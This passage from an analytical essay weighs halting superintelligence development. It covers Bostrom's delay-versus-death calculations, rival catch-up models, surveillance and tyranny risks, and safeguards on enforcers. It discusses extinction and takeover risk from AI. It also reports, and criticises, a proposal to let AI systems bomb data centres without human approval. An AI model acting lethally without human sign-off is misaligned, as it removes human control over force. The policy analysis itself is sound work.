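The main objection to the fourth premise is that people would also die because of the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die each day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

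If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths from its first day, a 16-month delay would lose as many lives as that reduction in risk saves. To save at least as many lives as it loses, a halt would therefore have to lower the risk by at least 0.75 points for each year it lasts. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by 7.5 points, and somewhat more in practice, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

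The longest halt worth accepting depends on the size of the risk. On these assumptions, someone who puts the total risk at 2% should accept a halt of at most 32 months, even if it would eliminate the risk entirely. The reduction in risk from 75% to 40% in the AI Futures Project's example would justify a halt of about 47 years, although achieving it in that example required only about one year.

Other assumptions give very different answers:

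| Change to the example | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|
| None | 16 months |
| Other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which superintelligence would end | 14 months |
| Superintelligence has a 20% chance of failing whenever people build it | 20 months |
| It would prevent only half of all deaths | 32 months |
| Those it saves gain 10 years each, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 5.3 years |
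| 100 billion future people count, each at a tenth of the weight of a living person | 3 years |
| The same future people count fully | 18 years |

Counting future people favours a longer halt, because extinction would prevent their lives while a delay would only postpone the benefits they receive. But it also makes other dangers more important. If 100 billion future people count fully and the world faces that 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, the 18 years fall to about six.

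#### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if they always died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares building it immediately with never building it. It does not make a 97% risk acceptable if a few years of research could lower it.

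Bostrom's next model lets people wait. Let p be the initial risk, r the rate at which research reduces it, m<sub>0</sub> the present yearly death rate and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after success. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates, it produces these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
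|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A 10% fall here is relative, for example from 50% to 45%. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and research is fairly slow. Fast research is soon finished, and when research is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile.

In the case with a 9.4-year delay, people would launch superintelligence while the risk that everyone dies was still about 19%. Another year of research would lower that risk by about two percentage points. But under Bostrom's assumptions, 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have lived if the launch had succeeded.

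Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. He derives it from an average of 40 remaining years by assuming that people die at a constant rate, but 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people is only 0.75%. Using the lower rate in the same formula raises the recommended delay from 9.4 years to about 20. This is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. On his other assumptions, the right delay for this case is between the two.

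If people care less about the distant future, waiting becomes more attractive, because the centuries of extra life that superintelligence might bring lose much of their value. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be far better than life now. People who dislike large gambles should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date for superintelligence than the young and comfortable, so a halt would most hurt people who are already badly off.

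Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the systems exist and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most from studying the systems themselves. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The AI Futures Project also wants the slowdown to come late, when more capable models can help with safety research. Miotti wants a halt early, because he thinks better algorithms and smaller chips could make a ban impossible to monitor within a few years.

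In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the position that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports "abhorrent." In the paper's forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people matter, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He explains in his preface to the forum version that he left out an analysis focused on extinction risk to save space and may never write it. His results are therefore a good estimate of one downside of waiting, but they cannot settle whether to wait.

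#### What would remain available

Some medical progress would continue during a halt on superintelligence. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would allow specialized AI for biology and medicine, and would permit more uses as understanding improved. If such systems prevented a third of the deaths that superintelligence would, each year of waiting would mean 40 million lives lost instead of 60 million. But the paper also acknowledges that safety research might not progress quickly or predictably, so nobody could promise patients a date when the halt would end.

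The economic losses from a halt would be heavy at first. Under one policy that Gan considers, a developer spends 7.5 months only on safety research and then develops with much of its computing power still reserved for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The developer's customers lose about half the value of its services over two years, but only 4.1% over five. A halt of several decades would cause much larger losses.

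To limit the cost, the think tank IFP wants AI development to slow down only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies could then move computing power and staff to new applications of existing models. This would avoid a needless halt if the danger never appeared, but someone would have to detect it in time.

### What rivals would gain

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing to 50 is not enough because the driver needs to stop. He concluded from Amodei's November essay that Amodei was proposing a speed closer to 85.

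If one country halts, its rivals can keep going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which a country six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. The follower slows as it gets closer because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy. The leader could therefore pause briefly without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. Some national rules that lower the leader's own risk can raise the world's, because the rival catches up when both have highly capable systems.

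Miotti would avoid this problem with an international prohibition. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower every government, including its own. Amodei thinks people can build such systems safely, in which case it matters a great deal who builds them.

The two positions can be compared directly. Let w be the increase in a rival's chance of winning if one country halts, c the chance that the rival keeps control of what it builds, and b how bad its rule would be, where extinction is 1. The halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

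w × c × b.

If w is 40%, b is 0.5 and the rival's chance of keeping control, c, is 50%, the halt must remove more than 10 percentage points of risk. If c is only 5%, the halt must remove more than one point.

A mutual halt removes the immediate threat but can still help one side more than the other. Forethought fears that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in chips, and that publishing new algorithms would close the gap in methods. If the deal then failed, China would be better placed to win the race, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A's benefits outweigh this danger.

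A long halt would also become harder to maintain if chips accumulated. In Gan's example, the follower initially needs 12 months to reach the halted frontier but less than six after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. Voluntary cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are illustrative, but they are another reason to limit chips as well as training.

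### The vulnerable world and its police

The longer a halt lasted, the more power governments might need to enforce it. Bostrom made the general argument for such power in 2019, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilization that invented it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from simple materials.

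Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably prevent crimes, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will use a destructive technology. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts for more than a decade.

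Better methods might eventually let anyone with a few chips build superintelligence. Inspecting large data centres could then no longer protect the world, and governments might have to watch ordinary people. Bostrom imagined a society in which everyone wore a device with cameras and microphones, and computers screened the recordings for signs of danger. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his vulnerable world hypothesis, he writes that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would "offer protection against a wide spectrum of civilizational vulnerabilities". He adds that the strength of this reason for supporting them depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

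The most serious objection to a global authority is that it could become a lasting tyranny. Dictatorships have usually ended through foreign defeat, revolt or a struggle over succession. A worldwide dictatorship would have no foreign enemies, and its surveillance could identify rebels before they organized. Bostrom discusses such dangers himself, and his argument is conditional. It does not recommend that governments build such a system now.

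Whether a halt is worthwhile can depend on how long it lasts. As a rough example, suppose a halt lowers extinction risk by 10 percentage points, but each year the enforcing authority has a 0.5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The cumulative chance of tyranny is about 5% over ten years and 14% over thirty. If such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, the thirty-year halt still does more good than harm, by the equivalent of three points of extinction risk. If it would be as bad as extinction, the thirty-year halt does more harm than good, but the ten-year halt is still worthwhile.

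Racing to build superintelligence could produce a tyranny too, because a government or company that controlled the only one might not need anyone's consent. MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would create some authoritarian risk but believe the present course creates more. Their claim is plausible while inspectors need to watch only chips and a few thousand specialists, but it would be much weaker if inspectors had to watch every home computer.

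### Limits on the enforcers

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and the ones that last longest also create the most power. A leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions needs no new authority, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but a national security exemption could move the most dangerous work into the military. A global prohibition could close that loophole, but it might become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

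A halt could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each new group of officials may have good personal reasons to postpone the decision again if they are healthy enough to benefit from waiting.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date would force officials to justify each extension, but it would also make a halt more likely to lapse. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, a halt has a 35% chance of surviving ten annual renewals and a 59% chance of surviving five renewals at two-year intervals. Every developer would also know when to have its chips ready, so a halt that lapsed overnight could release the whole overhang at once.

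Different parts of the agreement should therefore expire at different times. Powers to search homes, read messages or question researchers could lapse every year unless legislators renewed them. The cap on training could last longer and then rise in steps. Legislators would then review the powers that are easiest to abuse most often, and there would be no set date for a new race to begin.

#### Divided control

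Governments could divide control of the chips so that none could use them alone. Under Plan A, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would stop unless China kept sending encrypted permission. China's would be in Canada and would depend on American permission. If one country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

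Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a rival's data centres for breaking the halt, because it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, or the cheater could rebuild quickly. By 2040, this could mean destroying most of both economies. Even a few days of hesitation might be too long. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would give machines a power that the halt was supposed to keep from them.

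Divided control protects the two governments from each other but does little for anyone else. If both wanted to silence a critic, neither would have a reason to object. Other countries would need votes on the body that supervises the inspectors, and the people who set the limits should not also decide who has broken them.

#### Courts and simple rules

Judicial review would help people whom an authority had wrongly accused. The sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on suspected supporters of al-Qaeda are a useful precedent. The businessman Yassin Kadi, whose assets were frozen in 2001, could not see or contest the evidence against him. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure that applied the sanctions to him. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases.

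Courts are a weaker check on government when the evidence is secret and only the government appears before the judge. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although officials changed some applications in response to its concerns. China's courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to restrain it. An agreement would need an international tribunal whose members could see secret evidence, and a lawyer to argue for the accused.

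Simpler rules leave less room for abuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power applies to all frontier companies equally, whereas a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Officials cannot easily miscount chips to target a company, although the number of chips is only a crude measure of danger.

The agreement could also set a permanent minimum size for the chip clusters that inspectors may search for. If dangerous training became possible below that size, governments would have to negotiate new powers openly instead of extending the old ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that everyone might die because of this limit if the negotiations failed, but someone who fears permanent tyranny as much as extinction might still want the limit.
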